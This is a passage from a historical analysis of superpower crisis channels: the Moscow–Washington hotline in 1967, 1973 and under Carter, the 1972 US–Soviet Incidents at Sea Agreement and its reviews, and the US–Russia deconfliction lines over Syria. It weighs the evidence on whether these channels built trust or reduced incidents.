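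On 6 June the governments were slower than the hotline. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, settled its terms at a session that ended at 3 a.m., but Kosygin didn't send his message for another ten hours. Johnson's reply reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had begun negotiating, so the American ambassador told his Soviet counterpart what was in it. Later a Soviet deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. The ambassadors agreed on a ceasefire resolution, and 45 minutes after Moscow's approval reached the Americans in New York, Kosygin used the hotline to tell Johnson about it.

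Johnson's message that day also addressed a claim by the Soviet press and the Egyptian government that American forces had joined the war. American diplomats had already complained in Moscow, to little effect. Johnson now suggested that Kosygin check for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". He had deliberately kept his Mediterranean fleet far from the fighting. Moscow asked the crews of its ships in the area whether American aircraft had taken part. They reported that none had, and the claim disappeared from the Soviet media.

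Kosygin didn't tell Johnson about the check or its result, so Johnson had no way of knowing that his message had succeeded. American diplomats therefore kept rebutting the accusation, and the next day Johnson complained to Kosygin that it had led to mob attacks on embassies and to seven Arab governments breaking off relations.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. American forces on their way to the ship might have looked as though they were entering the war, so Johnson wrote to Kosygin that they were only going to investigate. This was the only exchange of the six days that the American side began. Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message. He passed the information on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. According to an American document that Simon and Simon cite, Johnson's considerateness made "a big impression on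 the Russians".

Two days later, Israel had accepted the ceasefire resolutions but was still advancing in Syria, and the Soviet Union had just broken off diplomatic relations with it. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, his government would take all necessary actions, "including military", and that these actions could lead to a clash between the superpowers. He also asked for Johnson's views.

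The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours that day. Without making a threat in return, Johnson wrote that Israel had accepted the ceasefire, was about to stop and did not mean to occupy Damascus. He also asked for help reaching the Syrian government, because the United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, and Kosygin confirmed that he had contacted it. Meanwhile, Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast, which McNamara described as a signal of American determination.

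### Which messages the leaders believed

The 19 messages contained five kinds of content, and some contained more than one. The reasons in the last column are inferences from what each leader knew and did.

| Content | Example | Response | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | American forces are going to the *Liberty* to investigate | Kosygin believed it and told Egypt | Neither side wanted a clash over a rescue, and a lie would soon have shown |
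| Reassurance about the sender's own forces | American aircraft are not in the war | Kosygin accepted it, and the press charges stopped | He already doubted the charge, and Soviet ships could check |
| Reassurance about an ally | Israel is stopping its attacks | Kosygin accepted it at first, then disputed it | Israel kept fighting, and Johnson did not control it |
| Bargaining | Terms for a ceasefire and withdrawal | Each leader treated it as the other's opening position | The two wanted different terms |
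| Threat | Moscow may act militarily | Johnson moved his fleet and pressed Israel harder | Moscow had warned publicly and broken relations with Israel |

Kosygin believed some of Johnson's messages and disputed others, even though the same two leaders used the same line throughout, so the hotline alone can't explain the difference. His response seems to have depended more on what he could check and what Johnson could control.

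Johnson's assurances about Israel were a particular problem because Kosygin could not easily tell whether Johnson was lying or unable to control his ally. Johnson seems to have been sincere. He had pressed the Israeli prime minister to honour the ceasefire, and was annoyed when the promises he received proved empty. But Kosygin saw only that Israel was still attacking.

The assurance about the carriers is the best evidence that the hotline made a difference. It resembles the reassurance with evidence discussed earlier, except that Johnson didn't need to supply the evidence. The same complaint had achieved little through diplomats, but the hotline took it to Kosygin, who could have ships questioned. Simon and Simon argue that Kosygin took Johnson's word at face value, citing his statement to Egypt's ambassador that Johnson had personally vouched for American non-involvement. But Kosygin also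 gave the ambassador a second reason, that Soviet intelligence had noticed nothing unusual. Simon and Simon acknowledge in their earlier article that he had never believed the charge. The message probably did more to make him act on his existing doubt than to change his mind.

Bargaining over the hotline went badly. Kosygin wanted Israel to withdraw behind the old armistice lines, and Johnson insisted on free passage through the Straits of Tiran. Their messages on 6 June repeated positions on which their ambassadors had deadlocked five hours earlier. Simon and Simon conclude that short written messages between leaders are a cumbersome way to negotiate, and that most of the negotiating has to happen through a lower-level channel.

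The ultimatum raises a more serious criticism of hotlines, that they can make a crisis worse. Miller says the line can calm or inflame a crisis depending on what leaders send over it, and thinks it briefly inflamed the one on 10 June. Four years later, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message to Moscow whose purpose, he wrote in his memoirs, was "to keep up the pressure". However, a private threat may be less dangerous than a public one, since the sender can retreat from it with less embarrassment. Kosygin seems to have retreated from his, as he sent no more threats.

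A fast line can also let leaders finish an exchange before slower sources of information reach them. On 10 June, Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, had instructions to find out informally how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. He had lunch with Raymond Garthoff of the State Department, but by then the leaders had finished their exchange. If it had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide without that information. Miller adds that leaders who write directly to each other can leave most of their own officials uninformed, and that a vague message is sometimes better than a clear one because it lets the other side back down. Allies may also suffer if the superpowers settle matters that affect them before they can object.

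The line's effect on events in June 1967 is very difficult to determine. The two governments were also communicating through embassies and the United Nations, and American diplomats reported the attack on the *Liberty* in both capitals at the same time. The fighting ended on 10 June at least partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights. Johnson, who was not a neutral judge, told Kosygin two weeks later that their messages had helped to ease the situation.

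The archives are good evidence of what the leaders wrote, when each message left and arrived, and how American officials reacted, but much weaker evidence of how the Soviets reacted. The Politburo recorded its decisions but not the details of the arguments behind them, and Simon and Simon warn that Soviet leaders sometimes wrote documents to justify themselves afterwards. Much of the evidence about what Kosygin believed therefore comes from memoirs, later histories and American papers.

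### Temporary trust and the war of 1973

By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic communications were as fast as the hotline or faster, yet leaders kept using it. In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon explain this by treating the line as a shared symbol of trust. A leader who uses it acts as if he trusts his rival, which invites the rival to do the same. The two don't have to be friends, and the trust lasts only until the crisis ends or one of them disappoints the other.

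They expect this to work only if both leaders consider the situation a crisis and keep their messages strictly between themselves. The line should matter most when the leaders do not personally trust each other. Privacy helps because a leader writing only to his rival has less need to look tough to his own side. The arrangement survived a small breach in June 1967, when Soviet officials revealed that the leaders were using the hotline. The White House confirmed this but refused to discuss the messages.

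The main evidence from 1967 is a change in Kosygin's tone. His letter of 27 May, sent through ordinary channels, held Johnson responsible for Israel's behaviour and threatened to help its victims. On the hotline nine days later, he wrote about the great powers' shared duty. But a war had begun in between, Kosygin's allies were losing, and he needed Johnson's help, so he might well have written just as politely by any other route. The ultimatum of 10 June is also hard for the theory to explain, because it was private, passed between leaders and concerned what both considered a crisis. Simon and Simon answer that trust had declined as Israel's conduct diverged from Johnson's assurances.

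The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is a better test, because the leaders had a choice of channels. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had built considerable personal trust over two years of letters and two summits. They exchanged 30 messages that month, but only eight over the hotline, which by then was the slower route. Just before the fighting began, Kissinger suggested that the Soviet ambassador use the hotline to contact Moscow. The ambassador telephoned instead, because he regarded the hotline as reserved for leaders.

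Brezhnev first used the line on 23 October, after Israel had broken a ceasefire that Moscow and Washington had arranged. He complained of "treachery" but wrote that he still expected Nixon to enforce their agreement. Nixon replied quickly, accepted responsibility for Israel's actions and promised to see that the ceasefire held. Brezhnev seemed satisfied, and the two returned to their usual channels. But the fighting continued, and Nixon wrongly told Brezhnev that it had stopped.

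Brezhnev sent the most dangerous message of the crisis through ordinary channels, not the hotline. He proposed a joint Soviet–American force in the Middle East and added that the Soviet Union might send troops alone if Washington refused. According to Simon and Simon, he expected Nixon to read the letter as a plea from someone he trusted. American officials treated it as a threat and raised the alert level of their forces. Nixon then described the letter in general terms at a press conference, which Brezhnev considered a breach of confidence.

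Late on 26 October Brezhnev used the hotline again, and Nixon replied twice the next day. In his second reply Nixon reported, this time accurately, that Israel had let a supply convoy through to an encircled Egyptian army and that the fighting was nearly over.

Brezhnev probably saw some special value in the hotline, since he chose it when his confidence in Nixon was failing, even though it was slower. He may have wanted privacy, or a way to show Nixon how serious matters had become, rather than to express trust. Either way, using the hotline gained Nixon a fresh hearing but couldn't make up for false information about the ceasefire. Simon and Simon studied only two crises, both of which ended peacefully, so they can't compare them with one in which leaders used the line and failed.

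### How Carter and Brezhnev wore the line down

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline more freely. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) examines six exchanges between Carter and Brezhnev from 1977 to 1980, all of which Carter began. By the paper's standards, none concerned a crisis between the superpowers. The paper argues that the leaders' shared understanding of how to write on the line gradually broke down, including the expectation that they would stay calm and show each other respect.

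In March 1977, six weeks into his presidency, Carter used the hotline to answer an angry letter from Brezhnev about nuclear arms negotiations. His message was hopeful and conciliatory, but receiving it over the emergency line alarmed Soviet officials. Brezhnev replied through ordinary diplomatic channels, and the Soviet government asked Carter privately and indirectly not to use the hotline that way again.

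Carter used the hotline again in October 1978, about the civil war in Lebanon. He asked Brezhnev to use his influence with Syria, and Brezhnev asked him to restrain Israel. Both wrote warmly. This was not a superpower crisis either, so using the hotline outside an emergency did not by itself ruin the correspondence. The two governments wanted something similar in Lebanon and each had an ally to restrain, which may be why this exchange went better than the others.

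The next exchange went badly. In February 1979, soon after the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had visited Washington, China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he had not conspired with the Chinese, but in his message he never explicitly denied it, and he lectured Brezhnev about the use of force. Brezhnev answered that Carter should address his appeals for restraint to China, and asked whether the timing of Deng's visit was a coincidence.

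That September Carter demanded changes to a Soviet brigade in Cuba. American intelligence had recently discovered the brigade, although it had been there since 1962. Carter told Brezhnev that his government felt "genuine and deep concern" about it. According to Simon and Simon, Carter did not feel this concern privately but was under domestic pressure to look strong. Brezhnev replied that the story was contrived and that the brigade would stay.

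Miller warns that a dishonest government could use a hotline to spread false information, and the exchange about Cuba came close to this. Carter's message was polite and professed sincerity, but Brezhnev knew how long the brigade had been in Cuba, so he had good reason to doubt the message, and the line's special status did not make him believe it.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter sent Brezhnev what he later called the toughest message of his presidency, demanding a prompt withdrawal. Brezhnev claimed in reply that Soviet troops had entered at the Afghan government's request. Carter wrote beside this claim that the leaders who had "requested" the troops "were assassinated". He then made the private exchange public by discussing Brezhnev's reply on television, and accused him of not telling the truth.

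Carter's last known use of the line was in December 1980, when he feared that Soviet forces would enter Poland. A 134-word message mainly gave notice of a public statement. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had argued for using the hotline because it had already been used outside a crisis. Brezhnev did not answer. Simon and Simon suggest that he had kept replying to Carter until then to preserve the line for future leaders, and could safely ignore him once Carter had lost the November election.

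Brzezinski's argument is direct evidence that one unusual use of the hotline made another easier. It is harder to show that misuse made the messages less believable, because relations were deteriorating for other reasons, above all Afghanistan, and the leaders would probably have written angrily by any route. Brezhnev's silence over Poland also has a simpler explanation, since he could have said little without giving in to Carter. The hotline survived, and the Arms Control Association reports that the two governments used it several more times during Ronald Reagan's presidency.

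### Since the Cold War

Researchers know much less about the other episodes. Neither government has published a list of uses, and most of the surviving correspondence is harder to consult than the 1967 messages. Crypto Museum lists uses during the 1991 Gulf War and in the aftermath of the 2003 Iraq war, but gives no texts showing what the leaders wrote or how they reacted.

It is sometimes unclear whether leaders used the hotline in recent cases. Shortly before the 2016 American election, President Barack Obama warned Russia not to interfere in it by hacking, and some newspapers reported that he used the "red phone". By then the two governments also had a voice link, a foreign ministry link, a line between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and a channel for cyber incidents, and Crypto Museum considers it unclear which channel he used. The warning was a demand backed by at least an implied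 threat, so it is poor evidence about coordination or reassurance whichever channel he used.

In December 2021, less than three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin discussed Ukraine by video on the bilateral voice link, which is separate from the hotline. The historian Bernd Greiner said in DW's *Ukraine war* (August 2023) that outsiders did not know whether leaders had used the hotline since the invasion, because governments do not disclose its use. He was more worried that established communication between the two countries' armed forces, and between their diplomats, had almost broken off, which he said had not happened even at the height of the Cold War.

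## What the navies' record shows about the Incidents at Sea Agreement

In 1967, the year Johnson and Kosygin first corresponded over the hotline, American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The collisions caused only dents and broken guardrails, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said that future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet Navy, replied that it was "not hard to imagine" what might follow if colliding ships fired at each other. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks the collisions were probably accidents, because the Soviet fleet was growing quickly and many of its captains had little experience of manoeuvring at close quarters.

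The manoeuvres that led to the collisions were deliberate. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer USS *Walker* while it was trying to keep them from disrupting a carrier's flight operations. (Pedrozo dates this to May 1968, a year later than other accounts.) By then the fleets had had nearly a decade of such encounters, including low passes by aircraft, mock attacks and "shouldering", in which one ship pushes another off its course. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew.

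The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. McKinney (2019), in a review of the history *Incidents at Sea*, says Soviet officials apparently feared a rash young officer might start a confrontation between the superpowers. President Nixon's planned visit to Moscow then gave the negotiators a deadline. Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the bomber crashed.

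### The rules and the reporting route

Most of the conduct rules answer a particular kind of harassment.

| Practice | Rule in the 1972 agreement |
|---|---|
| Shouldering and close shadowing | Ships keep well clear of each other, and a ship watching the other navy must not endanger or embarrass the ship it is watching |
| Disrupting a carrier's flight operations | Ships stay out of the way of vessels that are launching or recovering aircraft or taking on supplies |
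| Mock attacks | Ships and aircraft don't simulate attacks, and ships don't launch objects towards passing ships |
| Low passes over ships | Aircraft approach with caution, perform no aerobatics over ships and drop nothing hazardous near them |
| Shining lights at night | Ships don't illuminate each other's bridges |

The ban on mock attacks probably matters most in a crisis, because a captain can't tell a mock attack from a real one until very late. But once mock attacks are rare, a captain who sees one has more reason to think it is real, so a single mock attack may be more dangerous than it was when such attacks were common.

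Ships in sight of each other must also signal what they are doing. They can use the international codes or signals the two navies have agreed on, and the navies created a signalling system in the first year of the agreement. The 1998 maritime consultation agreement between the United States and China left that system out, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

The navies give three to five days' notice of dangerous activity through ordinary warnings to mariners and aviators. Complaints that the naval attachés can't settle go to the yearly review. The first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships, as the Federation of American Scientists explains.

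The negotiators never agreed on how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. Soviet officials wanted the agreement to specify distances in metres or miles, while the Americans wanted general standards of conduct based on the international rules for preventing collisions. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the two governments could sign only because the Soviets gave way, on the understanding that the question could be reopened. A fixed distance would have made violations easy to prove from radar records. Without one, officers at a review can agree on where an aircraft flew and still disagree about whether its pilot broke the rules.

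### One ship's complaint

In spring 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, into the Barents Sea to observe Soviet antisubmarine exercises. American officials counted six violations of the agreement by Soviet ships and aircraft near her between 11 and 18 April. They protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, but two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April. The agreement's yearly review was due to start in Moscow on 12 May.

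These incidents led Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, to consider postponing the review. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley asked the Pentagon's civilian leadership to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. A legal adviser there, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a delay a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. He added that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the violations were a reason to hold it. His argument prevailed, and the American delegation was in Moscow two weeks later to discuss the *Harlan County*.

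David Winkler, the agreement's leading historian, describes this episode for the Naval Historical Foundation but does not report how the Soviet officers answered the complaints. His account therefore shows that the reporting route stayed open under pressure, but not that it changed Soviet behaviour. The protest in Washington evidently did not stop the harassment at once.

### A hundred incidents, then forty

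The best-known figure for the agreement's success is a fall in incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo repeats it, and his only source is a 2009 article about confrontation in the South China Sea by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents or how they defined one. He opposed a similar agreement with China, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the original's success. But McVadon favoured an agreement with China, and he was writing 37 years after the original was signed.

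Without a definition, an "incident" might be a collision, a pass within some distance or any encounter that led to a protest. Before 1972 there was no agreed rule to violate, and afterwards captains had a reporting route that could have encouraged them to record minor cases. The number of encounters is also missing. If the fleets met at close quarters 1,000 times in the first year and 400 times in the last, a fall from 100 incidents to 40 would mean that captains were meeting less often but behaving as before.

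Other evidence also points to a decline. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), Warner wrote in a foreword that the accord had greatly reduced the number of incidents, but he had negotiated it. Winkler's history finds that incidents became fewer and less severe. McKinney accepts this but criticises the book for using virtually no Russian sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officers thought the Americans or they themselves were usually in the right. A Soviet count of incidents, if one exists, may differ.

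A fall in incidents could have at least three other explanations. The first is détente, the general improvement in relations that produced nearly a dozen agreements at the same Moscow summit. It could explain a drop between 1972 and 1974, but it does not easily explain the 1980s, when détente was over and the Navy secretary, John Lehman, still described incidents as far below their earlier level.

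Changed deployments are harder to rule out as an explanation. According to Moss, Winkler traced the incidents of the 1960s to the growth of the Soviet fleet, the American war in Vietnam and the resulting closeness of the two navies. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, within the two years the figure covers. A better test of this explanation came that October, when the Arab–Israeli war drew nearly 150 American and Soviet warships into the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports that no serious incident occurred between them and partly credits the agreement. So the fleets could avoid serious incidents even when crowded together, though commanders on both sides also had unusually good reasons to be careful that month.

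A third possible explanation is that Soviet captains became more experienced. If inexperience caused many of the early collisions, they would have had fewer after a few more years at sea, even without the agreement. None of the published figures can separate this effect from the agreement's.

Lehman's remarks to reporters in 1983, shortly after that year's review, are more persuasive than the totals. He said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting, "and those practices stopped." The Soviets complained about the way American fighters joined up on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Détente or a withdrawal from Vietnam would not obviously explain why a particular practice stopped after a particular meeting. However, Lehman named no dates or practices on the Soviet side, and he was defending his own service's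 policy. Logs from a few squadrons before and after a review would be better evidence than his account.

### A Korean airliner and the Black Sea

On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, and the Soviet Navy tried to interfere. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who took part in the reviews on the American side, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement".

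The United States protested through the channel the agreement prescribes. Admiral Foley, who had supported postponing the review three years earlier, was by then commander of the Pacific Fleet. He recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything, they should "cut it out", and said they stopped. At the 1984 review, Kurth found the Soviet officers open about what their ships had done and anxious to restore confidence.

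The rules did not prevent the harassment in this case, but the complaint seems to have ended it, even in one of the worst periods of the Cold War, when neither government believed the other's public account of the airliner. The evidence comes from American officers looking back, and the Soviets may have had other reasons to stop. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* quotes Captain Edward Melanson, another member of the US delegation, who thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement politically because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. In terms of the earlier model, this political value gave the Soviet admirals more to lose by abusing the channel than the safety of their ships alone. The added status is a disadvantage for the other side, and Pedrozo later argued against an agreement with China partly because it would raise the standing of the Chinese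 navy.

The Black Sea incident of early 1988 was a different sort of test, because the two governments disagreed about the law. President Carter had begun a programme in 1979 to assert navigation rights that other countries disputed, and two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea under it. They claimed innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross such waters peacefully. The Soviet government called it a provocation, and two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships. The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas, so it was unclear under its rules who was at fault.

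Better communication would not have prevented this collision. The crews were following their governments' orders, and Griffiths thinks each government understood the other's message. He also thinks the captains' ability to talk directly helped keep the encounter controlled, so the damage was slight.

The review four months later was more productive than the public statements. A Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative", and the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that his own government back off. The two governments settled the matter at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989. The Soviet Union accepted the right of innocent passage, and the United States indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right through such voyages.

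Mustin could hardly have made that concession at a press conference. Still, the Cold War was ending by 1989, and the governments might have reached the same bargain without him. The case is also some evidence against the idea that a crisis channel must be narrow. The officers discussed whether a policy was sensible as well as how ships had maneuvered, and this seems to have helped. But they could only make recommendations, and they left the bargaining to their governments.

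### How the reviews survived

Naval officers led the delegations, and diplomats attended as advisers. After one serious incident, a State Department adviser reported being "utterly amazed" at how frank and objective the exchanges were compared with ordinary diplomacy between the two countries. Griffiths attributes this to a professional culture shared by sailors of different nationalities. An officer who has handled a ship near a carrier knows which mistakes are easy to make, and can discuss one without calling it aggression.

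It also helped that the two sides kept the details of their consultations secret so that officers could speak freely. Mustin's agreement with the Soviet complaint depended on this secrecy, and the changes in procedure that Lehman described probably did too.

The officers were also careful to keep other disputes out of the reviews. In 1980 the Soviet delegates kept reminding their guests that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan, which expressed the separation that the reviews needed. The Americans showed their displeasure by cutting back the hospitality instead of canceling the talks. In 1979 the visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport. Two years later they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia, and in 1982 the defense secretary forbade the American delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. The talks themselves remained cordial.

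The yearly schedule may have mattered as much as any of this. Because the agreement required a meeting, Hayward needed permission not to hold one and had to explain what postponement would gain. If each review had needed a new invitation, the officials who wanted to punish Moscow in 1980 could have prevented the meeting by doing nothing.

Rapport between the American and Soviet admirals began with a lie. Before the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel ordered the American delegation not to boast or look for secrets, and to be "absolutely, completely honest" with the Soviets. The Soviet delegation's luggage missed a connection in New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know the next morning where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Weinel later said he never understood why he had said this. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast,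 and for the rest of the visit he told people how honest Weinel was.

The lie presumably worked because it looked like a confession. A Soviet admiral in Washington would have expected his hosts to search his bags, and could see no reason why one of them would admit to it falsely. This is the kind of reasoning by which a listener is supposed to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and here it gave the wrong answer. (Weinel is the source of the story, and Alekseyev may just have enjoyed the joke. When Weinel landed in Moscow a year later, his hosts checked their watches while they produced his luggage in about four minutes.)

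The falsehood did no harm because nobody's safety depended on it and nobody exposed it at the time. A lie about a submarine's track could have done harm. Weinel's story also shows that judging a channel by how much the participants say they trust each other can be misleading, since Alekseyev's confidence rested at first on something untrue. The later meetings, where each side could compare the other's account with its own records, presumably sustained that confidence.

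### Close passes after 2014

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 ended most regular contact between the two navies. The reviews continued, although Moss mentions breaks of several years without dating them. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft flew repeatedly past the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, at one point coming within an estimated 30 feet. The two navies held their review that June, and the head of the US Navy, Admiral John Richardson, said the Americans had used it to explain that such behaviour was "just not helpful". Copp, reporting his remarks for *Stars and Stripes*, puts the meeting in Naples, but the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (the Incidents at Sea Agreement) and the Russian news agency TASS both put it in Moscow.

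The flights continued. In February 2017 a Russian jet passed within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, flying at about 300 feet and more than 500 knots. The navies held another review in Newport that July, but in November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. This is a poor result compared with Lehman's account, in which practices ended once somebody raised them. In 2016 Winkler still regarded such passes as rare exceptions in a 44-year record, but nobody can say how rare they were without a count. Cameras also made each pass more visible than a similar one would have been in 1975.

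One explanation is that Russian commanders wanted the flights to be seen. A review can correct a pilot who misjudged his distance, but it has much less effect on a government that ordered him to fly close. The old dispute about distances also returned. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, complained in 2016 that the agreement set no minimum distance, and a Russian deputy foreign minister suggested the next year that the two governments could update it.

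Moss thought fixed distances might now be worth accepting. Radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure, and aircraft no longer need to come close to gather information. He also worried about American captains, whose standing orders require them to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent. A fast pass at deck height leaves them seconds to decide whether the pilot has shown such intent. But Congress had restricted cooperation with the Russian military because of Ukraine, and Moss expected this to hinder any revision.

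A study of agreements between Russia and individual NATO members, available through Russia Matters, found significant gaps in coverage even where states had kept their agreements in force.

### The reviews since 2022

The navies met in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington a year later. They did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, but met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, the agreement's 49th anniversary. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) lists the subjects as interceptions of aircraft and encounters between ships, but does not report what either side complained of or conceded.

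That appears to be the last review the US Navy has announced. In 2012 the two delegations marked the fortieth anniversary with vodka at the Naval Observatory in Washington. Winkler wrote in May 2022 that nobody should expect a party for the fiftieth, though he thought the agreement was meant for just such a time. In *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) considered it unclear how well the existing arrangements would cope with incidents at sea.

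That same month, on 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American reconnaissance drone over the Black Sea, and American operators had to bring the drone down. It was the first physical contact between the two militaries since the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023). In November, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov blamed Washington for reducing the channels of dialogue to a minimum, as reported in Interfax's *Russian, U.S. reps hold consultations on 'irritants' in bilateral relations* (2023).

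On 5 February 2026 the two governments agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue that had been suspended since the autumn of 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). The dialogue is between senior commanders, and Meduza's report on it (2026) names General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff. Its return does not mean that the naval reviews have resumed. They may have stopped after 2021, or the navies may be meeting without announcing it. The privacy that lets officers speak freely also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the reviews continue.

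Such reviews are still possible during the war. Moskva 24 reports that Norway, a NATO member with its own 1990 incidents agreement, held consultations with Russia in Moscow in December 2025 and planned another meeting for late 2026. Norwegian officers also talk to Russia's Northern Fleet every week. The Russian embassy in Oslo complains that these arrangements are not working fully and blames NATO's activity in the Arctic.

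Denmark has no such agreement with Russia. Kartashov (2026), writing in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reports that the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said in October 2026 that the Danish government had refused to discuss one. The embassy said that a Danish helicopter had come within 10 metres of a Russian warship in June, and that a Russian corvette had fired two signal flares towards another Danish helicopter in September. Kartashov gives only the Russian side. The embassy announced the refusal on social media and presented it as a rejection of de-escalation, so Moscow was using the proposed agreement as propaganda before the two navies had a channel to protect.

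## What the record shows about the US–Russia line over Syria

Naval officers had months to prepare a complaint for the reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but American and Russian officers dealing with Syria sometimes had only minutes, and their governments backed opposite sides in the civil war. In late September 2015, the day after Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin met at the United Nations, a Russian general walked into the American defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that the United States stop flying over Syria, according to Weiss and Ng. The United States, which was leading a coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) there, kept flying. On 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety.

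### The memorandum and the telephones

The text of the memorandum that set up the line is secret at Russia's request. According to the Pentagon, it requires aircrews to fly professionally at all times and use agreed radio frequencies, and it creates a working group to handle problems. VOA reported that it also provides for a "safe distance" between aircraft. The Pentagon's press secretary would not reveal the distance but said American crews knew it exactly. The 1972 naval agreement gave ships' captains no such figure. Russia's deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, called the memorandum a positive step and said it covered drones as well as crewed aircraft, according to Interfax's *Communication, mutual aid channels to be established* (2015).

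The main line ran from the American air operations centre at Al Udeid, in Qatar, to Russia's air base at Khmeimim, in Syria. Two native Russian speakers handled the American side of the conversations when a reporter visited in August 2017, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*. A second line, for ground operations, had just opened in Kuwait. Protothema's *How one phone line keeps US & Russia from fighting in Syria* (2017) describes a small room with two workstations and a black telephone labelled "Russia phone". A senior officer started each call on the speakerphone, and one of four interpreters translated his words into Russian. The Russians added English speakers only late that year, so the Americans had apparently translated in both directions until then, unlike on the 1963 hotline.

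Most calls concerned places and times. Major General David Nahom, a senior officer in the air campaign, told The Washington Times (2017) that the Russians would announce a strike and ask whether the Americans had any "friendlies" on the ground there. In mid-October 2015 Putin complained that Russia had asked which targets were certainly terrorists, and then which places it should avoid bombing. He said it received no answer to either question. The second refusal is harder to defend, because sharing a list of places not to bomb is close to the purpose of a deconfliction line. But the list would also have shown Russia where to find the rebels Washington supported.

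The Obama administration at first wanted only mid-level officials to talk to the Russian defence ministry. That changed in November 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian jet near the Syrian border. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, contacted his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, and told him that American forces would defend themselves if necessary. By 2017 the two militaries were talking at several levels.

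| American side | Russian side | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers at Al Udeid | Duty officers at Khmeimim | Flights and air strikes |
| Ground cell in Kuwait, from summer 2017 | Russian headquarters in Syria | Troop movements and dividing lines |
| Commander of the coalition | Commander of Russian forces in Syria | Disputes between their forces |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Chief of the General Staff | Incidents that might draw the two countries into a fight |

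Use of the lines seems to have risen and fallen with the danger. The air line carried 10 to 12 calls a day in August 2017 and 15 to 20 by October. Between those months, the two countries' allies converged on the same stretch of the Euphrates, and Russian aircraft hit US-backed fighters. By December, the team on the ground line was calling its work "sporadic".

The officers also used their contacts to divide territory. By August 2017 they had agreed on a line that started southwest of Tabqa, curved east to the Euphrates and then followed the river towards Deir ez-Zor. Russian-backed forces kept mostly to the west of the line, and American-backed forces kept to the east. The main exception was al-Tanf, an American garrison near the borders with Jordan and Iraq, which had its own 55-kilometre security zone. American officers did not talk to the Syrian government, so they relied on the Russians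 to pass on whatever concerned it.

### Deir ez-Zor, September 2016

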